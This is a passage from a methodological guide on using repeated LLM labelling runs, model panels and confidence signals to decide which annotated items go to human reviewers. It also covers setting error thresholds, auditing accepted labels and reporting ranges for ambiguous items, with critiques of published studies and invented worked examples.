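Ten repeated runs take ten calls per item, while the panel in Kim et al. took five and the panel in He et al. took six. Model prices matter more than these counts. Suppose a strong model costs 2 cents per label and a small one 0.1 cents. For 10,000 items, the options would cost as follows.

| Design | Cost per item | Cost for 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs of the small model | 1 cent | $100 |
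| One run of the strong model and four small ones | 2.4 cents | $240 |
| Ten runs of the strong model | 20 cents | $2,000 |

A panel can therefore be much cheaper than repeating an expensive model, which may not be the most accurate anyway. On the uses of "like", Tichý and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 narrowly beat GPT-6 Astra, but the much cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash beat both. They tested the two expensive models on only one of their nine tasks because of the price.

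The number of runs needed also depends on their purpose. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, found that combining three to five runs made labels for finance and accounting tasks far more consistent. That may be enough to choose a majority label, but not to show that an item's label is stable.

A project that reviews every item on which models disagree can stop calling models for an item as soon as two labels differ. This saves few calls when most items are unanimous, because those items still need every call. In Kim and colleagues' classroom data, 71% of the utterances would have needed all five calls.

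Providers may also charge less for text that stays the same between requests, such as the codebook, so Tichý and colleagues' software keeps that text separate from the item. The discount applies to repeated runs and to panels of models, but each reworded prompt needs its own stored copy.

A panel takes more work to set up, because each model may need its own message format and a separate account. Some data, such as the British police logs, can't go to commercial providers. A panel for such data could include only open models that run locally, like two of the five that Kim and colleagues used.

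## Trials that send uncertain cases to human reviewers

A trial of routing needs to score the final labels, after people have reviewed the uncertain items, and compare the result with random review. Human labels usually agree with a human reference better than model labels do, so replacing any 300 model labels with human ones tends to raise the score. The signal is useful only if using it to choose the 300 raises the score more than choosing them at random. Few trials make that comparison, and most use stated confidence or disagreement between models instead of label entropy.

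*CoAnnotating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) proposed using entropy to assign simpler items to a language model and harder ones to people, according to *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort* (Tavakoli and Zamani, 2025).

### Accepting only unanimous labels

In *Decoding Unstructured Text*, Boehnke, Pontikes and Bhargava (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decide whether press release headlines described a company acquisition, with up to 25 runs per headline at temperature 1. They accepted a headline only if every run gave the same label, which amounts to an entropy threshold of zero. The other headlines stayed unresolved, so the study measured the quality of the accepted labels but not the effect of sending the rest to a reviewer.

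Accuracy was measured as the correlation between the model's labels and the experts'. More runs barely changed it unless the model's stated confidence also had to average 100%, in which case 25 runs raised the correlation by about 0.15. The gain probably has little to do with the labels themselves, because an average of 100% requires a rating of 100 in every run, and each extra run adds another chance of a lower rating. GPT-4 with detailed instructions also had to leave about half of the headlines unresolved to reach a correlation above 0.8.

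An appendix tests agreement between runs without any confidence threshold. Accepting only the headlines on which all runs agreed, instead of every headline, raised the correlation by 0.017, compared with 0.19 for the strictest confidence threshold.

That is a poor result for repeated classification, but the design probably understates the signal. The 0.017 is an average over every number of runs from 1 to 25, and with one run every headline is unanimous by definition. Even after 25 runs, GPT-4 with basic instructions was unanimous on 96–97% of headlines, so dropping the rest could hardly change the result. Boehnke and colleagues also excluded the 133 of 1,155 headlines on which two experts disagreed, which are the ones most likely to be classified differently from run to run.

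In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) had GPT-5.4 screen 1,131 titles and abstracts for a review of how people interpret gaze. They did not route uncertain records to human reviewers, but their counts allow an estimate of what routing would have caught. Two runs of the same set-up disagreed on 94 records, 29 of which were eligible for the review.

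Each run kept 82–83% of the 316 eligible records, so it missed about 55. The runs disagreed on 29 eligible records, which means that both missed the same 40 or so. A reviewer who read all 94 disputed records would have recovered about 15 of the 55 that a single run missed, roughly three times the four or five expected in a random 94. Nearly three quarters of the missed records would still have been hidden. More runs might expose some of these. The team only verified eligibility for records whose full text somebody read, so the real number of missed records may be higher.

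### Stroke records from 24 Korean hospitals

The CLUES framework ends with human review, but it calculates entropy from confidence values that the language model produces, not from repeated labels. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-linked and uncertainty-based staged framework for phenotype validation using large language models*, used it to assess stroke-related hospital stays from the imaging reports of 1,739 patients. If a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to one category and 0.1 to another, the entropy is 0.47 bits, even if the model would return the same label in all ten of ten runs.

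In the first stage, the model gets a prompt without examples, and the framework averages an ensemble of outputs. Cases with low entropy keep their label. As in Ding's cascade, the others get a second automatic attempt before any human review. The prompt for this attempt includes similar low-uncertainty cases as examples. A person then reviews the charts of the cases that remain uncertain.

| Stage | Cases settled | Weighted F1, low uncertainty | Weighted F1, high uncertainty | Overall F1 after the stage |
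|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 507 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.840 |
| Prompt with retrieved examples | 280 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.878 |
| Manual review | 285 | – | – | 0.955 |

Entropy separated correct labels from incorrect ones well, especially in the first stage. The second stage cut the number of charts to read from 565 to 285, but the labels it accepted were much less reliable than those accepted in the first. If the retrieved examples carry the model's own labels, a confident mistake could also spread to similar cases. A hospital that cares more about accuracy than reading time could skip the second stage and review all 565 charts.

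Of the 1,072 test cases, 27% went to manual review, a reduction of about 73% compared with reviewing every case (the paper rounds this up to 75%). A rough calculation suggests that the choice of cases mattered. If F1 behaves like accuracy and the reviewer is always right, reviewing 285 cases chosen at random after the second stage would raise the score from 0.878 to about 0.91, well short of the 0.955 achieved.

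The gain may depend on assuming a perfect reviewer. Lee and colleagues scored the results against physicians' labels. If they also used those labels as the manual reviews, every third-stage answer would count as correct. A real reviewer who misjudged one chart in ten would add about 28 errors.

### Three models classifying code

In *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 to decide which code files to send to human reviewers. They tested this on 2,770 files in 277 programming languages, with four tasks of increasing difficulty. A person reviewed a file if all three models gave different answers, or if two agreed but their confidence was below 0.8. They report that this reduced human work by 100%, 92%, 66% and 32% on the four tasks.

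They did not compare these results with random review, but the last column gives an estimate based on their figures. The estimate assumes that o1, the most accurate single model, labels every file and that people then review the same share of files at random, as accurately as they reviewed the disputed ones.

| Task | Share reviewed | o1 alone | Three models plus review | o1 plus random review (estimate) |
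|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript or not | 0% | 98.6% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| Web development or not | 7% | 92.9% | 95.5% | 93.2% |
| Five kinds of web code | 33% | 85.7% | 94.1% | 90.5% |
| Naming a new category | 67% | 45.2% | 85.5% | 79.3% |

On the first task, people reviewed no cases and o1 alone did at least as well, so routing did not produce the 100% saving. On the hardest task, accuracy rose by 40 percentage points, but having people label any two thirds of the files would have produced about 34 of those points. On the third task, the advantage is about 3.5 points, less than the published margin of error of 8.6 points.

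Unanimous labels were also unreliable on the hardest task, where the three models were wrong about 16% of the time when they all agreed on a new category. Overall accuracy was 85.5%, lower than the roughly 92% implied by the published figures for unanimous and reviewed files. This is probably because the system also accepts confident two-to-one votes, which neither figure covers.

Unlike many such studies, this one reports the reviewers' accuracy, which was 96–100% on the files they saw. Those rates may be inflated because the reviewers saw the models' answers and reasoning, and the developers who produced the reference labels could also use AI tools.

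### Ratings of search suggestions

A search engine may respond to an ambiguous query with a question and several options to click. Tavakoli and Zamani had four models rate 1,034 of these questions, with their options, from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as overall quality and how well the options cover the query. Each model ran once, at temperature zero, and stated its confidence. The system accepted the majority rating if the average confidence was high enough and the four confidence values were close together, and marked the rest as needing review.

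No reviewer took part in this study either. Tavakoli and Zamani gave each flagged item the majority rating of three crowd workers from the original dataset and used the same ratings to score the final result, so every flagged item counted as correct. They report that the method cut human effort by 24% to 45% while keeping agreement high, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones.

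The reviewed items all match, so any remaining mismatch is among the accepted ones. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts of model ratings against crowd ratings. They compare the accepted ratings with those Claude 3 Haiku, one of the four models, gave to all 1,034 items.

| Aspect | Minimum confidence, maximum spread | Share reviewed | Kappa, best single model | Kappa after review | Accepted ratings that differ from the crowd | Claude 3's ratings that differ, all items |
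|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 90, 14 | 55% | 0.33 | 0.76 | 51% | 61% |
| Quality | 80, 10 | 74% | 0.26 | 0.78 | 53% | 53% |
| Coverage | 75, 12 | 74% | 0.38 | 0.84 | 71% | 63% |
| Diversity | 80, 12 | 76% | 0.31 | 0.85 | 68% | 64% |
| Order of options | 75, 6 | 70% | 0.16 | 0.79 | 60% | 68% |

On every aspect, at least half of the accepted ratings differed from the crowd's. On three of the five aspects, the accepted ratings matched the crowd's no better than Claude's ratings of all the items did, so the signal did not identify ratings that were safer to accept. The high kappas come mostly from copying the crowd's answers for 55–76% of the items. Most of the mismatches were by a single point, and three crowd workers can't definitively settle whether a suggestion deserves a 4 or a 5, but these results are still weak evidence for routing by stated confidence.

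The way the system measures disagreement may be part of the problem. It uses the spread of the confidence values, not of the ratings, so four models that gave four different ratings with 90% confidence each would pass. The savings are also slightly smaller than reported, about 22% to 40%, because people first have to label 10% of the data to choose the thresholds.

### Routing in moderation, crash records and screening

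Work from 2026 has moved further towards signals that need only a single call. For example, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) studies a cheap content moderation model that returns a probability with each decision. A measure of spread was better at finding posts on which people disagree, while the model's own confidence was better at reducing the harm from wrong decisions. The two kinds of uncertainty were nearly unrelated, so a moderation team needs one signal to find posts that divide its users and another to avoid harmful mistakes.

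*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses vote entropy across five agents and semantic entropy over ten samples as two of its baselines on a set of 1,000 social media comments. The goal is to identify the quarter of comments on which human annotators disagreed most, rather than the comments the model got wrong.

The amount of human review needed can look very small if the review covers only one kind of error. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) uses a model's probabilities to extract facts from police crash reports, such as whether alcohol was involved. It estimates what share of the model's positive findings a person must check before 90% of the positives are right. For nine variables together, the share was 0.8% on held-out data, but it rises to 6.9% if every case that the main analysis excluded counts as a model error. Reviewers check no negative findings, so they would never see a crash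 where the model missed the alcohol.

*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) shows another way that a reduction in human review can be misleading. A model scores AI agents' attempts at tasks, and only attempts with middling scores go to a person. In one test, a standard method for setting the score thresholds automated 98% of the judgments. It was supposed to exceed the allowed error rate at most 5% of the time, but it did so in 17.5% of resamples. The method treated eight attempts at the same task as independent, although their outcomes were strongly related.

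Literature reviews already use routing. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a systematic review, used two Llama models to screen abstracts and had people decide the cases where the models disagreed or had low confidence. In a human-labelled sample, one model found 67.5% of the eligible studies and the other found 80%. The review concludes that neither model was good enough to exclude studies on its own.

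### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Many calculations of savings leave out the reviewer's own errors. *BatteryLake* (2026), a system for organising data on battery ageing, is unusually open about this. People check the entries on which the model has low confidence, and the paper calculates the remaining error "assuming reviewer decisions are correct". Without that assumption, the formula needs a second term:

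$$\text{final error} = c\,r + (1-c)\,h$$

Here $c$ is the coverage, $r$ is the error rate among accepted labels, and $h$ is the reviewer's error rate on the rest. If a system accepts 70% of items and 5% of those are wrong, the final error rate is 3.5% with a perfect reviewer and 6.5% with a reviewer who is wrong on 10% of the flagged items.

The one-in-ten figure may be optimistic, because routing gives reviewers the hardest items. The political scientists recruited by Nakamura and colleagues agreed with each other on only 60% of the texts on which the models disagreed. In the study of headlines by Boehnke and colleagues, two or three trained students together reached a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.6 with the experts, and it took five or six to match GPT-4 with detailed instructions. A project that sent its unresolved headlines to a couple of students might well have made its labels worse.

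*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes directly measuring, among other things, how often reviewers approve a wrong machine output, how often they change a correct one, and how often two reviewers agree. A project can estimate the first two by mixing items with known answers into the review pile. How much review is worth paying for also depends on how much harm each kind of error does (see "Setting a threshold and checking the cases nobody reviews").

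More review also brings diminishing returns. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a model flags existing labels that may be wrong, and people correct them. Label quality rose quickly with the first corrections and then levelled off, apparently because people saw the most obvious errors first. An average saving can therefore hide how little the last few hundred reviews improved the labels.

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), which covers extracting details from clinical trial plans, directly compares uncertain items with random ones. Two experts checked the 40 items with the lowest stated confidence and confirmed the model's answer on 35. They also checked 24 random items and confirmed all of them. All five errors were among the low-confidence items, as one would hope, but the samples are very small. If the errors had been scattered at random over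 the 64 items, they would all have landed among those 40 about 9% of the time. Finding no errors in 24 random items is also compatible with a true error rate of nearly 12%.

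## Setting a threshold and checking the cases nobody reviews

A threshold that worked in one project can fail in another, even with the same model. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) used GPT-4o's labels for three sets of texts, along with its stated confidence in them. One of their baselines accepted every label with a stated uncertainty below 0.1 and used an expert's label for the rest. In the finished datasets, 3.0% of labels were wrong for the political bias of news articles, 7.1% for misinformation and 10.1% for headlines about global warming. Users therefore need to test the signal on their own items.

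### Testing the signal on a labelled sample

The test requires a few hundred human labels. The user runs the model ten times on every item, groups the items by the number of votes for the majority label, and draws a random sample from each group. Someone labels the sampled items without seeing the model's answers, and the user counts the model's errors in each sample.

The following project of 10,000 items is invented.

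| Votes for the majority label | Items | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,000 | 2% | 140 |
| 8 or 9 | 1,800 | 12% | 216 |
| 7 or fewer | 1,200 | 35% | 420 |

The user doesn't know these error rates in advance and has to estimate them from samples. Samples of 200 per group would contain about 4, 24 and 70 errors, which give 95% intervals of roughly 0.5–5%, 8–17% and 28–42%. The intervals don't overlap, so entropy predicts errors in this data. If the three rates had come out about the same, the user could stop paying for ten runs and choose items for review at random.

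A reviewer who is always right would catch 420 of the 776 errors (54%) by reading the 1,200 items whose most common label got seven votes or fewer. A random sample of 1,200 items would contain only 12% of the errors. Reading all 3,000 items without a unanimous label would catch 82% of the errors and miss the 140 among the unanimous items.

### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing a group pays when

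$$e \times C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{review}}$$

where $e$ is the group's error rate, $C_{\text{error}}$ is the cost of leaving an error in the data and $C_{\text{review}}$ is the cost of one review. The rule comes from Chow's work on pattern recognition, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If a review costs $2 and an error costs $10, it pays to review groups with an error rate above 20%. The table gives the total cost of reviews and remaining errors in the invented project.

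| Items reviewed | Error costs $10 | Error costs $20 | Error costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7,760 | $15,520 | $155,200 |
| 7 votes or fewer | $5,960 | $9,520 | $73,600 |
| 9 votes or fewer | $7,400 | $8,800 | $34,000 |
| All | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The user has to apply the rule to each group separately, because a pooled error rate can hide groups that aren't worth reviewing. The 3,000 items without a unanimous label have a pooled error rate of 21%, high enough to justify reviewing them all when an error costs $10. But most of the errors are in the 1,200 items with the highest error rates. Reviewing the other 1,800 as well raises the total cost from $5,960 to $7,400.

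The rule also assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes. Suppose the reviewer corrects 90% of wrong labels but changes 5% of correct labels to wrong ones. Among the items with eight or nine votes, this reviewer fixes about 194 errors and adds 79. Removing a net 115 errors is worth $2,300 at $20 per error, but the reviews cost $3,600. Among the unanimous items, the reviewer fixes 126 errors and adds 343, so reviewing them would make their labels worse, however much an error costs.

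Many users can't put a number on how bad an error is. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that two goals that don't need this number lead to the same kind of strategy as one that does. The user can set a maximum error rate for accepted labels and accept as many as possible, or set the number of labels to accept and minimise the error rate among them. In every case, the best strategy is to rank items by their chance of error, accept those below a cutoff and, if necessary, choose at random among items exactly at the cutoff.

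Many items tie on label entropy because ten runs produce few distinct values. With a budget of 2,000 reviews and the three groups above, the user would review all 1,200 items with seven votes or fewer and a random 800 of those with eight or nine. That would catch about 516 errors, or 66%. Separating eight votes from nine, or adding a second signal such as stated confidence, might catch more errors than choosing those 800 at random.

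### Auditing the unanimous items

Someone has to label a random sample of the accepted items to measure their error rate. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes this rate as the risk of a "silent" failure. Label entropy can't show whether 2% or 20% of the unanimous items are wrong, and neither can the reviewer's corrections, because the reviewer reads only the other items.

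Suppose the user audits 300 of the 7,000 unanimous items and finds six errors. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. Applied to all 7,000 items, that interval gives about 50 to 300 errors. If the reviewer catches 636 errors among the other items, the share of all errors caught could be from 68% to 92%.

An audit of 1,200 items with 24 errors would narrow the interval to about 1.3–3.0%, or between 90 and 210 errors. Whether the extra 900 labels are worth collecting depends on what error rate the user would accept. If they would accept 4% but not 10%, the 300-item audit is enough. Even if an audit of 300 items found no errors, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 70 errors.

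The sample has to be random. If the auditor picks items that look suspicious, the audit may find more errors, but the user can't use the result to estimate the error rate among the other 7,000. More runs can't replace an audit (see "What the spread of samples can show in principle").

### Different labels and new models

Even when the overall error rate is 2%, the rate for one label can be much higher. Suppose the items are messages to a town council, and the 7,000 unanimous labels consist of 6,500 requests with a 1% error rate and 500 complaints with a 15% error rate. There are then 65 errors among the requests and 75 among the complaints, or 140 in total. Checking the 500 unanimous complaints is a better use of the reviewer's time than checking the items with eight or nine votes, which have an error rate of 12%.

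A random audit of 300 items would include only about 21 complaints, with about three errors among them, which is too few to estimate the error rate for complaints. Auditing 150 items with each label would be better. The user then has to weight the two error rates by the number of items with each label to get the overall rate, because a plain average of 1% and 15% would give 8% instead of about 2%.

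*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) argues more generally for separate thresholds. Chow's rule is optimal when the probabilities of error are known exactly, but when they are estimated, a threshold for each class can give a better trade-off between errors and rejections. Errors may also be more serious for some labels than for others. A police force might accept a 5% error rate on reports labelled as homelessness, because someone will read them anyway, but not on reports labelled as having no sign of it.

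A new model requires a new test, even if it is more accurate. Suppose a new model in the invented project makes 500 errors instead of 776, but is unanimous on 9,000 items and wrong on 3% of them. Reviewing every item without a unanimous label now takes 1,000 reviews instead of 3,000, but leaves 270 errors instead of 140. Changing the prompt, temperature or codebook can have a similar effect.

Human labels for a random sample of all 10,000 items remain useful when the model changes, if the codebook stays the same. A sample drawn only from items on which the old model was unanimous doesn't represent the items on which the new model is unanimous. A project that receives new texts every month also needs fresh audits, because the texts may change even if the model doesn't.

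### A guaranteed error rate for accepted labels

Choosing the loosest threshold that meets an error target in a labelled sample is risky because that threshold may have met the target by luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) give a method that accounts for this in *Trust or Escalate*. They developed it for models that judge which of two texts is better, but it also works for labels.

The user sets a target, such as an error rate of at most 5% among accepted labels, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. Then the user labels a random calibration sample and tests thresholds in order, starting with the strictest. For each threshold, the user counts the errors among the accepted items and computes an upper bound on the true error rate. If $k$ of $n$ accepted items are wrong, the bound is the error rate $R$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur only 10% of the time:

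$$P(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k) = 0.10$$

The user keeps loosening the threshold as long as the bound stays at or below the target, then uses the last threshold that passed.

In the invented project, a calibration sample of 500 would contain about 350 unanimous items with seven errors. The observed error rate is 2% and the bound is about 3.3%, so accepting unanimous items meets the target. Also accepting items with eight or nine matching votes would give 440 items with 18 errors. The observed rate of 4.1% is below the target, but the bound of about 5.6% is above it, so the user accepts only the unanimous items. With 2,000 calibration items, the bound would fall to about 4.7% and the looser threshold would meet the target, but labeling the extra 1,500 items would cancel out most of the savings in reviews.

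Jung and colleagues tested the method on choosing the better of two summaries, with 500 calibration items and a target of 90% agreement with people. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it met the target 90.8% of the time. Choosing the threshold for GPT-4 from the observed agreement rate, without a bound, met the target only 47.5% of the time. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the full method could also use two cheaper models. But a threshold chosen to just meet a target in one sample can be expected to miss it about half the time in another.

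The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The calibration sample must be a random sample from the same population as the items to be labelled. A sample of 200 items from each vote group doesn't qualify without reweighting.
- The model, prompt and settings must stay the same.
- The method treats the human labels as correct, so it guarantees agreement with those labels. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which offers a newer guarantee of this kind, warns against reading it as a certificate of correctness.
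- The guarantee covers the average over all accepted items. It could hold overall while failing for complaints.

The guarantee holds even when the signal is poor, but fewer labels can then be accepted. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method that controls the expected error rate among accepted labels. On medical exam questions, with a target error rate of 10%, the method accepted 55% of the answers from a model that was wrong on 29% of the questions, but only 21% from one that was wrong on 40%. In Ding's audit, almost half of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers were wrong, so a threshold on label entropy would probably have to reject everything.

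It also matters which error rate a guarantee covers. The method by Candès and colleagues limits errors in the whole finished dataset and counts every expert label as correct. In their political bias task, the fixed cutoff of 0.1 left errors in 3.0% of the dataset, but the model had supplied only 17.8% of the labels, so about one in six of the model's accepted labels was wrong.

### What the reviewer sees

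A reviewer who sees the model's label may simply agree with it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to label 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination, using 20 categories such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quote. Some crowdworkers saw only the quote, while others also saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

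Without suggestions, a majority of the five people chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, they chose 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. One category, "Basing decisions on data", went from four quotes to 19. People also took longer with suggestions, an average of 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

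The suggestions in the experiment may not have made the labels worse, since people with 20 categories to remember may overlook some that apply, and a suggestion can remind them. But labels produced this way can't fairly measure the model's accuracy. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Similarly, if seeing the model's labels led an auditor to accept half of the wrong ones, the audit of 300 unanimous items would find three errors instead of six.

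Experts may be less easily swayed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily, in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. All four had experts doing tasks that fit their work. Three of the other nine did too, and they found much weaker effects. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

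The safest design is to hide the model's label, votes and reasons until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Mixing the audited unanimous items with the uncertain ones also helps, because a reviewer who knows that all ten runs agreed may read less carefully.

### One ruling, two reviewers or a new rule

One reviewer can't settle an item that divides experts, even when working blind. The specialists recruited by Nakamura and colleagues often disagreed with each other on the texts that had divided the models. If only one specialist reviews the flagged items, the user gets a definite label for each but doesn't learn which ones another specialist would have labelled differently.

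A user can check whether one reviewer per flagged item is enough by having two people independently label the first 100 or so. If they agree on 95, one reviewer is probably enough for the rest. If they agree on 60, the user should look at the 40 disagreements before paying for more reviews. Some will be slips that one of the reviewers recognises at once. If slips are common, a second blind reviewer is worth the money, because two people seldom overlook the same sentence.

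Other disagreements will arise because the codebook lacks the same rule, for example one on whether a polite report of a broken street lamp is a complaint. Revising the codebook then helps more than ruling on the items one by one. Clearer rules raised agreement considerably in the Cold War task described earlier. After a revision, the user must rerun the model and repeat the audit, because the labels and the set of unanimous items will have changed.

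Nakamura and colleagues recommend starting with a small random sample to see how often the codebook gives a clear answer, then concentrating on texts that several models classify differently. They would drop any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, since its disagreements may only show that it can't follow the instructions. They suggest continuing until clearer instructions no longer resolve the disagreements.

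### Reporting a total when some items stay ambiguous

Some studies need to report an overall figure, such as the share of speeches that use emotive rhetoric, even though careful readers disagree about some of them. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range, which they call ambiguity-aware bounds. Counting every ambiguous speech as "no" gives the lower bound, and counting every one as "yes" gives the upper bound. If 300 of 1,000 speeches are clearly "yes" and 100 are ambiguous, the share is between 30% and 40%.

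In a large collection, nobody can check every text for ambiguity, so the method combines disagreement between models with a random human sample:

1. Finish the codebook, then draw a random sample of texts. Reviewers decide whether each one is ambiguous, meaning that a second label is defensible under the codebook. Let $A_i$ be 1 if text $i$ is ambiguous and 0 if it isn't.
2. Have several models label every text. Let $\hat Y_i$ be the majority label (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), and let $\hat A_i$ be 1 if the models disagree enough to suggest ambiguity.
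3. Use the sample to correct the models' flags. With $S_i = 1$ for texts in the sample and $\pi$ as the chance of being in it, compute

$$\tilde A_i = \hat A_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi}(A_i - \hat A_i)$$

4. Compute the two ends of the range:

$$\text{lower} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-\tilde A_i)\hat Y_i, \qquad \text{upper} = \text{lower} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \tilde A_i$$

For example, suppose that models classify 10,000 texts and disagree enough on 1,500 of them to flag those as ambiguous. Reviewers then check a random 500 of the 10,000, so each checked text stands for 20. They find 20 ambiguous texts that the models hadn't flagged and 30 flagged texts that are clear. The corrected estimate of the number of ambiguous texts is 1,500 + 20 × (20 − 30) = 1,300.

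The lower end needs the same correction for texts with a "yes" label. If 8 of the 20 missed texts and 13 of the 30 wrongly flagged texts have that label, the number of ambiguous "yes" texts is 600 + 20 × (8 − 13) = 500. That leaves 2,500 clear "yes" texts, so the lower end is 25%. Adding the 1,300 ambiguous texts gives an upper end of 38%.

This calculation assumes that the models are right about every clear text, which the unanimous errors contradict. Reviewers can remove the assumption by also recording the right label for clear texts that the models got wrong. If the sample contained five clear, unflagged texts that the models had wrongly labelled "no", both ends of the range would rise by 100 texts, to 26% and 39%. Both are still sample estimates, so they need confidence intervals.

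The sample corrects the flags on average, however poor they are, so a user with only one model could base the flags on label entropy from repeated runs. Poorer flags would make the estimates less precise, but reviewers' mistakes are more serious. Missing an ambiguous text may make the range too narrow, whereas calling a clear text ambiguous only makes it wider than necessary. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever reviewers can't rule out a second label.

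They also applied the method to a regression about which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. Reviewers judged 24 of 200 randomly chosen speech segments to be ambiguous, and seven models labelled all 4,525 segments. A regression coefficient is a weighted sum of the labels, so the lower end of its range comes from giving each ambiguous segment whichever label reduces the coefficient, and the upper end from giving it whichever increases it. With about 12% of segments ambiguous, the choice of labels could reverse the sign of a coefficient. Two standard methods that gave every segment a single label produced much more precise estimates, but only because they ignored this ambiguity.

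The ends of the range are much less plausible than the values between them, because every ambiguous segment would have to support the same conclusion. Narrowing the range without assuming how the ambiguous segments should count requires a more precise definition of presenting climate change as a security issue.
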